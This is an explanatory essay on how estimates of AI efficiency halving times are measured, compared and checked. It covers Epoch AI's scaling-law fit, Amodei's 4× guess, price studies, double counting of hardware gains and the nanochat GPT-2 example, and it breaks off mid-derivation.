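# Halving times for AI efficiency: why estimates agree or disagree, and how to test a trend before extending it

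## What a halving time is, and three estimates that seem to agree

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer resources. A halving time measures the speed of this improvement as the number of months until a fixed level of performance needs half as much of some resource. The resource may be the computation used to build a model or the money a customer pays to run one. If a model of a given quality takes 100 units of computation to build today, and the halving time is eight months, an equally good model will take 50 units eight months from now and 25 units sixteen months from now.

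For large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, several well-known estimates fall close together. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, put three of them side by side:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published a halving time of about 8 months for the computation needed to train a model. The number comes from a statistical fit to some 230 language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.
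- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving by "maybe ~4x/year", which is a halving time of 6 months. The guess appears in an essay about Chinese competition, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.
- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, followed the prices of running models and attributed a fall of about 3× per year to better methods. That is a halving time of about 7.6 months.

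Epoch AI's statistical fit, Amodei's guess as an insider and a price study give halving times within two months of one another. Byrnes mocks the idea that this agreement confirms them, and argues that there are "three totally different stories" behind the numbers. Epoch AI's and Amodei's figures concern the cost of training a model, and Byrnes thinks both are misleading. He argues that Epoch AI's method counts some of the benefit of building bigger models as new invention, and that Amodei probably counts some hardware gains twice. The price study concerns the cost of running a model. Byrnes accepts its number, but explains most of it by distillation, the practice of training a small, cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also says that he wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models, so his objections need checking too.

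### Training, running and scoring a model

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the parameters after every error. Using the trained model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Researchers measure the computation in both stages in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication. A developer trains each model once, but every question a user asks requires more computation for inference.

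Training a model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Ho and colleagues also use this approximation. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A developer can reduce training compute by getting the same quality from a smaller model or from less text.

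"The same quality" also has to be measured, and two kinds of measure are common. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as GPQA Diamond, a collection of graduate-level science questions, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. The two measures can improve at different rates. For example, a model may get much better at answering science questions while barely improving at predicting ordinary encyclopedia text.

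A scaling law connects compute to quality. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. The version that Ho and colleagues start from is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, the average prediction error from which perplexity follows directly. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text grew. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text, and the constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to real models. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, and each further improvement costs more than the one before.

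### A curve that moves to the left

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the curve for a given set of methods rises to the right because more compute improves performance. Amodei illustrates this with made-up figures in which a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. The whole curve has moved left by a factor of two, and a halving time for training is the time the curve takes to move that far.

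A halving time describes the cost of a fixed level of quality, so a falling cost doesn't mean that companies spend less. Few leading laboratories try to stay at one level. In Amodei's account, companies put the savings into smarter models because a better model is worth so much to them, and their total spending goes up.

The same shift also lets a developer reach a higher level of performance with an unchanged budget. This leads to the idea of effective compute, which Epoch AI's Anson Ho defines in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A laboratory that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in last year's terms.

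Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the conventional model as C = A · T, where C is an index of capability, T is training compute, and A is the state of the algorithms. Researchers usually cannot observe A directly, so they measure C and T and attribute to A whatever growth in capability the extra compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth from the output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Growth in A therefore includes the effects of better training data and any error in the assumed link between compute and capability, as well as better algorithms. This makes its usual name, "algorithmic progress", a little too narrow, and Ho prefers "software progress".

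The simple picture also assumes the curve keeps its slope as it moves. If a new method helps large models more than small ones, the curve tilts and the size of the gain varies along it, so a single halving time no longer describes the change.

### Converting between annual factors and halving times

Some authors publish a halving time and others an annual factor, the number of times less of the resource that the same performance needs after one year. Suppose the annual factor is *a* and the decline is steady. After *t* months the requirement is a^(−t/12) of what it was. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *t* gives

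halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 3× per year this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. In the other direction, a = 2^(12/halving time), so Epoch AI's 8 months corresponds to about 2.8× per year.

| Annual factor | Log points per year, ln(a) | Halving time (months) | Total reduction after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 0.45 | 18.4 | 3.9× |
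| 1.68× | 0.52 | 16.0 | 4.7× |
| 3× | 1.10 | 7.6 | 27× |
| 4× | 1.39 | 6.0 | 64× |
| 10× | 2.30 | 3.6 | 1,000× |
| 60× | 4.09 | 2.0 | 216,000× |

Estimates span this whole range. Amodei gives 1.68× as the result of a paper his team published in 2020, and thinks the pace has sped up a good deal since. Ho's best guess in early 2026 was about 10× per year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. The 60× comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which analyzes models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

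The second column is the best one for comparing rates. Halving times understate differences between fast rates and exaggerate differences between slow ones. Moving from 18.4 months to 16.0 changes the rate by only 0.07 log points a year, while moving from 3.6 months to 2.0 changes it by 1.79, even though the difference in months is smaller. Averages go wrong for the same reason. For the slowest and fastest rows of the table, the average halving time is about 10 months, or 2.3× per year, while the average annual factor is about 31×, or 2.4 months. Averaging the log points gives 9.7× per year, or 3.7 months, and this is the only one of the three answers that doesn't depend on which unit each paper used.

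On the log scale, Epoch AI's figure is 1.04 per year, the price study's is 1.10 and Amodei's is 1.39. The first two are nearly identical. Amodei's is about a third higher, a difference that matters little over one year but compounds. Over five years, Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months reduces the resources needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of 181, while Amodei's 4× per year reduces them by a factor of 1,024.

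Another advantage of log points is that they add. Gains from hardware and gains from algorithms multiply, as Hernandez and Brown observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), so their logarithms add. Byrnes gives an example that shows why this is useful. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, and a recent program called nanochat trains a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a halving time of 9 months. This matches the familiar number, but it measures dollars, so it includes cheaper hardware. Byrnes guesses that the 600 might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the machines, and 8× from better data. In logarithms those parts are 1.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.1, out of a total of 6.4. Without the hardware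 gains, the halving time is 12.6 months, and with the learning algorithms alone it is 36 months. The split is a guess, but the arithmetic works for any split, and the same record can yield very different halving times depending on which gains are included.

### Who relies on these numbers

Forecasters use these estimates to project how capable future systems will be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5× per year from better hardware, 2.5× from growing investment and 3× from better algorithms to get roughly 10× more effective compute each year. Others use them to estimate how much of AI progress comes from software. In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that software efficiency contributes about 6.3× per year and additional compute 4.5×. The natural logs of these rates are 1.84 and 1.50, so software accounts for 55% of the total.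 If software contributed 3× per year instead of 6.3×, its share would be 42%.

The rate of improvement matters for policy because some proposals for governing AI identify dangerous models by their training compute. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves by 3× per year, then after two years a developer can match a model at that limit with a ninth of the compute, and the rule won't apply. At 60× per year, 1/3,600 of the compute is enough. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3× to 60× per year, concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering such thresholds, and that the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3× per year from algorithms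 and a further 1.3× from cheaper hardware, and argues that inspectors would have to monitor more computing equipment over time, or monitor a large amount from the start.

These estimates may matter most to people who model what happens when AI systems do AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks when progress would keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff. In its model, the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the efficiency with which it performs them both have to improve fast enough. Efficiency has to grow faster than research labour, which Tadepalli estimates grows by 0.86 log points per year. The baseline for efficiency is 0.92, so the ratio is 1.07 and the condition only just holds. That baseline is equivalent to a halving time of 9.0 months, and the condition fails if halving takes longer than 9.7 months. The margin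 is too thin for a firm answer, and an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

To decide whether the three estimates support one another, we first need to state what each one measures. We then need to check how researchers arrived at the training and price figures, using controlled experiments and newer models. After that, we can judge how strong the agreement is as evidence and how far we can safely extend the trend.

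## Write down what each number measures

Before comparing estimates, it helps to fill in the same short record sheet for each of them. Six questions cover most of the differences:

1. What level of performance stays fixed? Better training data can raise a model's scores on knowledge tests a good deal. It helps only slightly with predicting a fixed collection of text, as Byrnes points out in the comments under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. An estimate based on test scores therefore includes gains from data that an estimate based on perplexity mostly misses.
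2. Which resource do the authors count, and whose? Operations, chip-hours, parameters and dollars fall at different speeds. Distillation adds a complication, which Anson Ho illustrates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* with a small model called DistilBERT. It kept 97% of the abilities of its larger teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a saving of about 33× for someone who ignores the compute that went into BERT, and no saving at all for someone who includes it.
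3. Which models are in the sample? Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, the price declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.
4. Which years does the sample cover? The first years of a technology can be unusual. Gundlach and colleagues think this is one reason why they found slower price declines than earlier studies, whose data start in 2022 or 2023.
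5. What remains inside "algorithmic"? Besides better data, the word may cover distillation and software tuned to particular chips.
6. Is the number a measurement, a fit or a judgement? A researcher who trains an old model and a new one and compares the bills has a measurement. A fit also depends on the formula the researcher chose. Outsiders cannot recompute a judgement.

Here is the sheet for the three estimates that seem to agree:

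| Question | Ho and colleagues, 8 months | Amodei, 6 months | Gundlach and colleagues, 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance | Perplexity on Wikipedia text and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text | No particular test; coding tasks serve as an illustration | Score on GPQA Diamond or on a mock mathematics olympiad exam |
| Resource | Training FLOP, worked out from parameters and tokens | Dollars to train a model | Dollars to run the test, divided by a trend in hardware prices |
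| Models | Some 230 published language models | Models from leading companies, with no list | Open-weight models in the Pareto sample |
| Years | 2012 to 2023 | "Today" (January 2025); elsewhere in the essay, 2023 and 2024 | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Inside "algorithmic" | Model design, training methods, some effect of better data | Model design, software tuned to chips, possibly hardware; readers dispute whether data belongs | Data, distillation, model design, software tuned to chips |
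| Kind of number | Fit | Judgement | Fit to observed prices, with a hardware correction from another source |

The estimates differ on every line. Ho and colleagues' data end before the price data begin, so the two estimates cover separate periods. Ho and colleagues also leave out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, while the price study includes any effect post-training had on the scores.

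Combining estimates that measure different things can change a conclusion. Tadepalli's efficiency baseline, which only just meets the condition for an intelligence explosion, pools four estimates. Only one of them, 1.17 log points per year, measures how fast inference becomes more efficient, which is the rate that belongs in the model. The other three are for training, and Tadepalli added them because the inference estimate is based on few models and a short period. Using the inference estimate alone would give a ratio of 1.36 instead of 1.07, which meets the condition by a wider margin.

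### Amodei's 4× per year

Amodei published his essay about a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million for an earlier model, V3. Amodei wanted to show that this low cost fit the usual trend and did not weaken the case for US export controls on chips.

He describes the trend using "compute multipliers", improvements that give the same result with less compute. He says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium-sized ones of about 2×, and occasionally a very large one of about 10×. Multipliers compound, so a year with one medium-sized improvement and four small ones would give 2 × 1.2⁴, or about 4.1×.

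Amodei starts from the 1.68× per year in his team's 2020 paper. Hernandez and Brown, who wrote it at OpenAI, rebuilt published image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had. Amodei notes that 1.68× "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and guesses that the present figure is 4×.

The 1.68× and 4× estimates differ on nearly every line of the record sheet. The 1.68× is a measurement of the operations needed to recognize images, while the 4× is a judgement about the dollar cost of language and coding. The 4× may also include hardware gains, since Amodei lists new generations of chips among the things that shift the curve and later calls 4× the historical trend in *cost*. If it includes hardware, and hardware gets 1.3× cheaper each year, the remainder is 3.1× per year, a halving time of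 7.4 months. In that case, a forecaster who treated the 4× as software alone and multiplied it by 1.3 would count the hardware gains twice and get 5.2×.

Amodei's use of the 4× figure is consistent with measuring it in dollars. He compares DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". At 4× per year, an equally good model should cost 3 to 4 times less to train after that gap. Amodei judges V3 to be worse by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a cost about 8 times lower would be on trend. This calculation assumes the 4× rate, so it cannot test it. The essay also includes figures that imply a faster rate for the price of using a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks, and cost customers about 10 times less, which works out to 6.3× per year, or a halving time of 4.5 months.

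Directly after the guess, Amodei links to "another estimate". *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, an online commentary on his essay, names OpenAI's 2020 paper and Epoch AI's report of an 8-month halving time as two of his sources. Since Amodei introduces the 2020 paper separately, the other estimate appears to be the one by Ho and colleagues. If so, he knew their figure when he published his own, and the two estimates are not fully independent. He may still have reached 4× separately, since he sees results inside Anthropic that outsiders don't, and nothing in the essay suggests that he calculated it from Epoch AI's number. In an article for Epoch AI, Ho in turn mentions agreement with Amodei when arguing that software progress is fast.

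*The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* also shows what can go wrong without a record sheet. It treats halving times of 16 months in 2020, 8 months in 2024 and 6 months in 2025 as one accelerating trend. Partly on that basis, the commentary forecasts human-level AI by the end of 2025, which its author calls rough speculation. The first number is for image recognition, the second is for text prediction, and the third is a guess about cost in dollars. Some of the apparent acceleration may come only from measuring different things.

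### Counting one gain as both hardware and software

Byrnes has a different complaint about the 4×, which is that the total gain would be too large. If "every once in a while" means three times ever, the very large multipliers alone multiply to 1,000×. With the smaller ones added, he thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, or about 3.1× per year. Byrnes does not find this believable. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and he estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or roughly 30% per year. New methods for handling long documents matter too, but he does not know how to quantify them and doubts that they fill the gap.

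The remaining category is what Byrnes calls optimizations, the engineering that fits a calculation to particular chips. He accepts that these can save a lot of money, but the savings are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. They therefore cannot continue at 3× or 4× every year on a fixed set of machines. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's multipliers include engineering gains that an outsider would record as growth in hardware, and he gives two examples.

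An improvement in utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves, may only reverse an earlier loss. Suppose Anthropic is running at 60% utilization and doubles its number of chips. The larger cluster loses time moving data between machines, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then find a way to bring it back to 60%. They count this as a 1.5× improvement, because the same chips now do 50% more work. But from start to finish, twice the chips do twice the work. An analyst who multiplies the 2× growth in compute by a 1.5× algorithmic gain gets 3×, because the analyst has counted the recovery but not the drop.

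His other example is quantization, which means calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. A new chip can process a shorter number format quickly, and engineers adapt the training method so that the model loses little quality. The price falls by a factor of 1.3. The chip's extra speed would be useless without the engineers' work, but statistics on chips already include that speed as more operations per dollar. Counting the gain again under algorithms turns 1.3× into 1.69×. One commenter on the post notes that a chip from 2018 gets little from an 8-bit format. The saving needs both the new chip and the new method, so there is no natural way to divide it between them. An analyst can assign it to either, as long as they count it only once.

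How much these problems affect an estimate depends on which resource it measures. Ho and colleagues calculate training compute from the number of parameters and tokens, so a change in utilization cannot affect their figure. Utilization, number formats and chip prices all affect an estimate based on dollars. This difference alone makes it unsafe to assume that Epoch AI's 2.8× and Amodei's 4× measure the same quantity.

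### How well the objection holds up

Of the three points that readers of the post raised against Byrnes, the most damaging is that Amodei wrote about "the number today", so he never claimed that the 4× rate had held for seven years. Byrnes changed his wording slightly but kept the 3,000× figure. He would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when easier discoveries were still available. A commenter replied that far more people now work on the problem, perhaps with some help from AI.

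The essay mostly supports the commenter. Amodei mentions the 4× trend for only two past years, 2023 and 2024, which together make 16×. Adding five earlier years at 1.68× a year gives about 210× in all. Amodei thinks the pace rose after 2020, so his implied total is probably higher, but it need not be close to 3,000×. Byrnes's larger number depends on how he reads a loose phrase about very large multipliers. Even so, 16× in two years is far more than the 1.7× that Byrnes's 30% per year would allow, and that difference needs an explanation.

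Amodei's compute multipliers might include gains from better data, which would narrow the gap that Byrnes wanted to explain by double counting. One commenter assumed that compute multipliers obviously include data, and quoted the writer Dean Ball, who lists improved training datasets among their sources. Byrnes doubts this because Amodei's examples are changes to the model's design and more efficient ways of running it on the hardware. Amodei also discusses reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, under a separate heading. But he introduces his examples with "it could be", and the passage can be read either way.

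The remaining point concerns utilization. Published figures for large training runs and systems have stayed within a narrow range:

- Megatron-LM, 2019: 30%, on a single chip
- PaLM, 2022: 46%, on about 6,000 chips
- Llama 3.1, 2024: 38–43%, on 16,000 chips
- MegaScale, 2024: 55%, on 12,000 chips
- Llama 4, 2025: 39%, on 32,000 chips

The highest utilization figure is 1.8 times the lowest. The commenter who collected the figures was responding to an earlier version of Byrnes's post, which put the possible gain from optimizations at up to 20×. The commenter argued that most of this work only keeps up with the growth of clusters. Byrnes welcomed the data and added the argument to his revision. The figures rule out better utilization as a major source of lasting gains, but Amodei may still have double counted, because a long series of drops and recoveries would also produce roughly flat figures.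 Checking this would require a list of the multipliers he had in mind.

It is therefore reasonable to suspect double counting, though nobody has confirmed it. Amodei's number is most safely recorded as an insider's judgement of how fast the dollar cost of training fell around 2023 and 2024, which may include the effects of hardware and data. A forecast that uses it should not add a separate hardware trend.

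### One cost reduction under different rules

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 is a good exercise because the prices and running times are public. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes the work behind nanochat. His target was GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour, which comes to $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy reported beating the score in 3.04 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips (quoted in Willison 2026). At about $24 per hour for the machine, that costs $73.

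The fixed performance here is a test score, the resource is dollars, and the sample is two models seven years apart. Both costs cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. The score is also a little uncertain. According to the nanochat leaderboard's instructions, CORE can be noisy, so entrants should also report a second measure.

Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not divide the 600× among them. In his guess at the split, Byrnes gives data the largest share because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from a carefully selected collection of educational text, and the target is a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. His split gives these halving times:

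| Gains included | Total reduction | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 600× | 9.1 months |
| All except hardware | 100× | 12.6 months |
| Learning methods and data | 40× | 15.8 months |
| Learning methods only | 5× | 36 months |

The three estimates that agree count different things, so they would correspond to different rows. A dollar trend like Amodei's, if it includes hardware, corresponds to 9.1 months. The price study excludes only hardware, which would give 12.6 months. Ho and colleagues' method ignores optimizations and captures only part of the benefit of data, so it would give between 15.8 and 36 months.

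The split between hardware and other savings is uncertain, but Karpathy's figures allow a partial check. Training went from 5,376 chip-hours to about 24, a factor of 221, while the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3, a factor of 2.7. Byrnes took his 6× for hardware from a general trend of 30% per year. For these machines, that would mean an H100 does only 2.25 times as much work per hour as a TPU v3. If the true ratio were 8, hardware would account for a factor of 21 in the saving, and the halving time excluding hardware gains would be 17.5 months instead of 12.6.

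The halving time also depends on the end date. When Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, it needed about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2, according to Willison. At $24 per hour that is $288, which gives a halving time of 11 months since GPT-2's release in February 2019. By the end of January 2026, the same calculation gave 9 months. About three months of work on one program had shortened a halving time measured over seven years by two months. Karpathy adapted most of the improvements from modded-nanogpt, an existing project in which programmers compete to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible.

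## Check an estimate based on training compute

Ho and colleagues published their data and code, so outsiders can check the 8-month figure in detail. The method behind that figure developed from a simpler one, whose weaknesses led researchers to use statistics.

### Training models to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure a halving time for training is to pick a score, train old and new models until each reaches it, and compare the operations used. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They used AlexNet's score of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among a model's five best guesses. They then trained later designs with mostly standard settings until each matched that score. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed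 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass, which accounts for the 44× reduction and the 16-month halving time.

This method needs no theory of how compute affects performance, but small choices can still change the estimate. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. For every model except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that shrinks a model's adjustments during training, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4. If smoothing raised the final gain by that much, the gain without it would be 11× to 22×, and the halving time would be about 19 to 24 months.

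The choice of task matters more. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a halving time of 6 months. For the video game Dota 2, the halving time was 25 days, but that figure comes from one laboratory retraining its own system over two months. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing it with the progress of a whole field.

Hernandez and Brown's method also leaves out the advances that first made a score possible. Their 44× estimate starts with AlexNet, so it excludes AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems. For this reason, they think it may strongly underestimate progress in image recognition.

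### Easy and hard thresholds

Starting the count with an older method brings a different problem, because the compute savings can depend heavily on the target error rate. Suppose that as compute grows, an old method's error rate approaches 20% without ever reaching it, and a new method's approaches 10% in the same way. With equal compute, both methods exceed their limits by the same amount, and this excess halves whenever compute grows 16-fold. To reach an error rate of 60%, the old method needs 2.4 times as much compute as the new one. To reach 30%, it needs 16 times as much, and to reach 21%, about 14,600 times.

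Changing the threshold, while comparing the same two methods, changes how important the better algorithm seems. The old method can reach an easy threshold with little extra compute, so the better algorithm seems unimportant, but at a hard threshold it seems to explain almost all of the improvement. Epoch AI criticizes Hernandez and Brown's approach for this reason, and estimates that the measured pace could vary by about a factor of ten between easy and hard thresholds.

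Hernandez and Brown looked for this effect and found little. At the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a model from 2015, they got a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. But they started each count with the first model to reach the target accuracy, so they never tested an old design at an accuracy far beyond its ability.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided choosing a threshold. They fitted one formula relating performance to compute, data and date, using all the scores from about a hundred image-recognition models, so their estimate depends on the formula instead. They found a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 4 to 25 months. That range corresponds to efficiency gains of 8× per year down to 1.4×, and it includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

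### From 231 language models to a halving time

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, used the same approach for language. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the tests themselves. For 231 models, they had the data the formula requires, which are publication date, number of parameters, size of the training text, and perplexity on WikiText (a set of Wikipedia articles) or Penn Treebank. They used at most three models per paper so that papers with many similar models would not dominate. They also excluded distilled models, so distillation, which Byrnes blames for much of the fall in prices, cannot explain much of this trend.

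They then changed the scaling law so that parameters and text become more valuable over time. If *t* is the number of years since some starting date, a model with N parameters and D tokens performs as if it had

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

where g_N and g_D are growth rates in log points per year. If g_D is 0.69, for example, a token of text does twice as much good each year. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives

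L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × t)

where a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. The computer looks for the values of A, B, α, β, a and b that best match the 231 models. The main version omits E, the error that no amount of scale removes, because the data could not pin it down. Including it changed the halving time only from 6.1 months to 5.4.

The fit gives the growth rates as g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth in compute efficiency. The conference version of the paper has a = −0.001, α = 0.083, b = 0.038 and β = 0.030, so g_N is about −0.01 and g_D about 1.27. Their total of 1.25 log points per year gives a halving time of 6.6 months, close to the 6.1 months that Ho and colleagues report as the median of many repeated fits.

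Nearly all the measured progress therefore comes from better use of text, and that rate is one very small number divided by another. If β were 0.040 instead of 0.030 and nothing else changed, the halving time would be 8.9 months. The 90% interval for β is 0.020 to 0.050. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attribute most of the gain to parameters instead of text, although the estimated total is much more stable.

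The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. They compared the versions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the others, and checking how well it predicted the missing one. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models, but several others did nearly as well. All the versions assume a smooth exponential trend. The preferred one also assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale, and the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cast doubt on that assumption.

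One choice turns out to matter a great deal. Developers often train a model on the same text several times, and D can count the text once or count every repetition. Ho and colleagues tried five definitions:

| What D counts | Median halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The text once (main version) | 6.1 | 2.6 to 14.8 |
| Every repetition | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 |
| Every repetition, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 |
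| Repetitions at a declining value | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 |
| Repetitions at a declining value, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 |

A negative halving time means that models became less efficient, so the third definition cannot rule out that there was no progress. Ho and colleagues have a good reason to distrust a full count of repetitions, since a model learns less from reading the same page again. But their main definition can understate compute. Some of the papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes, and 6 × N × D misses most of that compute if D counts the text only once.

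Perplexity can fall for reasons that have little to do with better algorithms. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Their main estimate is that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the added text lowered it by more than three years of progress would. They expect such differences in training data to affect only a few models in their dataset, such as GPT-2. When they refitted the formula to models that had all been trained on the benchmark's own training text, the halving time was 5.7 months, close to the main result.

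Ho and colleagues also made a rough check with fixed thresholds. The compute requirement halved every 11.7 months among models that matched Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, and every 16.6 months among those that matched ALiBi, a later model. These rates are 2.0× and 1.7× per year, well below the 3× usually quoted. Each relies on a handful of models, and Ho and colleagues give them little weight. Still, the statistical trend implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, while no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000× gain. They acknowledge this, but add that such a pair would be unlikely to exist because nobody trained early designs with huge amounts of compute.

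### Which interval belongs to the 8 months

Both versions of the paper give a halving time of about 8 months in their abstracts. The March 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held that December, gives an interval of 2 to 22 months.

The wider interval, 2 to 22 months, is a 90% interval, though some sources call it a 95% interval. The paper uses both labels. The NeurIPS abstract and an appendix label it 90%, but one sentence in the main results labels the same range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, as 95%. A footnote shows that 90% is correct, because it gives a separate 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same estimate. Ho's later list of estimates for Epoch AI shows 1.5× to 64× per year as a 95% interval, which is the 2-to-22-month range converted to annual factors and seems to repeat the mistaken label. The *International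 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI capabilities and risks, cites a 2024 study for 2× to 6× per year, which matches the older and narrower interval.

The two abstracts also describe different calculations. One is the preferred formula alone, and the other pools the results of several formulas:

| Calculation | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3; 95%: 2.4 to 14.8) |
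| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (90%: 1.7 to 22.5; 95%: 0.9 to 24.6) |
| Interval in the abstract | From the preferred formula | From the pooled formulas |

Most of the apparent widening comes from this switch. Compared with its own earlier version, each 95% interval grew at both ends, but the preferred formula's upper limit rose only from 14.3 to 14.8 months, while the pooled one rose from 17.6 to 24.6. Ho and colleagues attribute the changes to rechecking the data and correcting errors, and to changing the pooling so that it better represents the disagreement between formulas.

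The 8-month figure stayed stable partly because of the same switch. The preferred formula's estimate fell from 8.4 months to 6.1, which raised the yearly efficiency gain from 2.7× to 3.9×, while the pooled estimate hardly moved. The safest entry for the record sheet is the pooled result from the later version, 7.5 months with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The slow end of the range is more informative than the fast end, because the lower limit of the 95% interval, 0.9 months, would mean a gain of more than 10,000× every year, and Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such fast rates.

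### Date and compute rise together

These intervals reflect noise in the data and disagreement among the formulas the team tried, but they don't account for an error that all the formulas share. One likely source of such an error is that developers were inventing better methods and training larger models over the same period, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. Epoch AI lists this among the study's limits.

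An estimate of algorithmic progress can only be as good as the estimate of how much model size helps, because the formula attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Laboratories train models of different sizes in the same year, and comparing a large model with a small one from that year shows how much size helps. If every laboratory trained models of the same size in a given year, and that size grew steadily, no statistical technique could separate the effect of size on the error rate from the effect of better methods.

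A simple example shows how sensitive the result is. Let all growth rates be in log points per year, and suppose that

capability growth = k × (compute growth + algorithmic growth)

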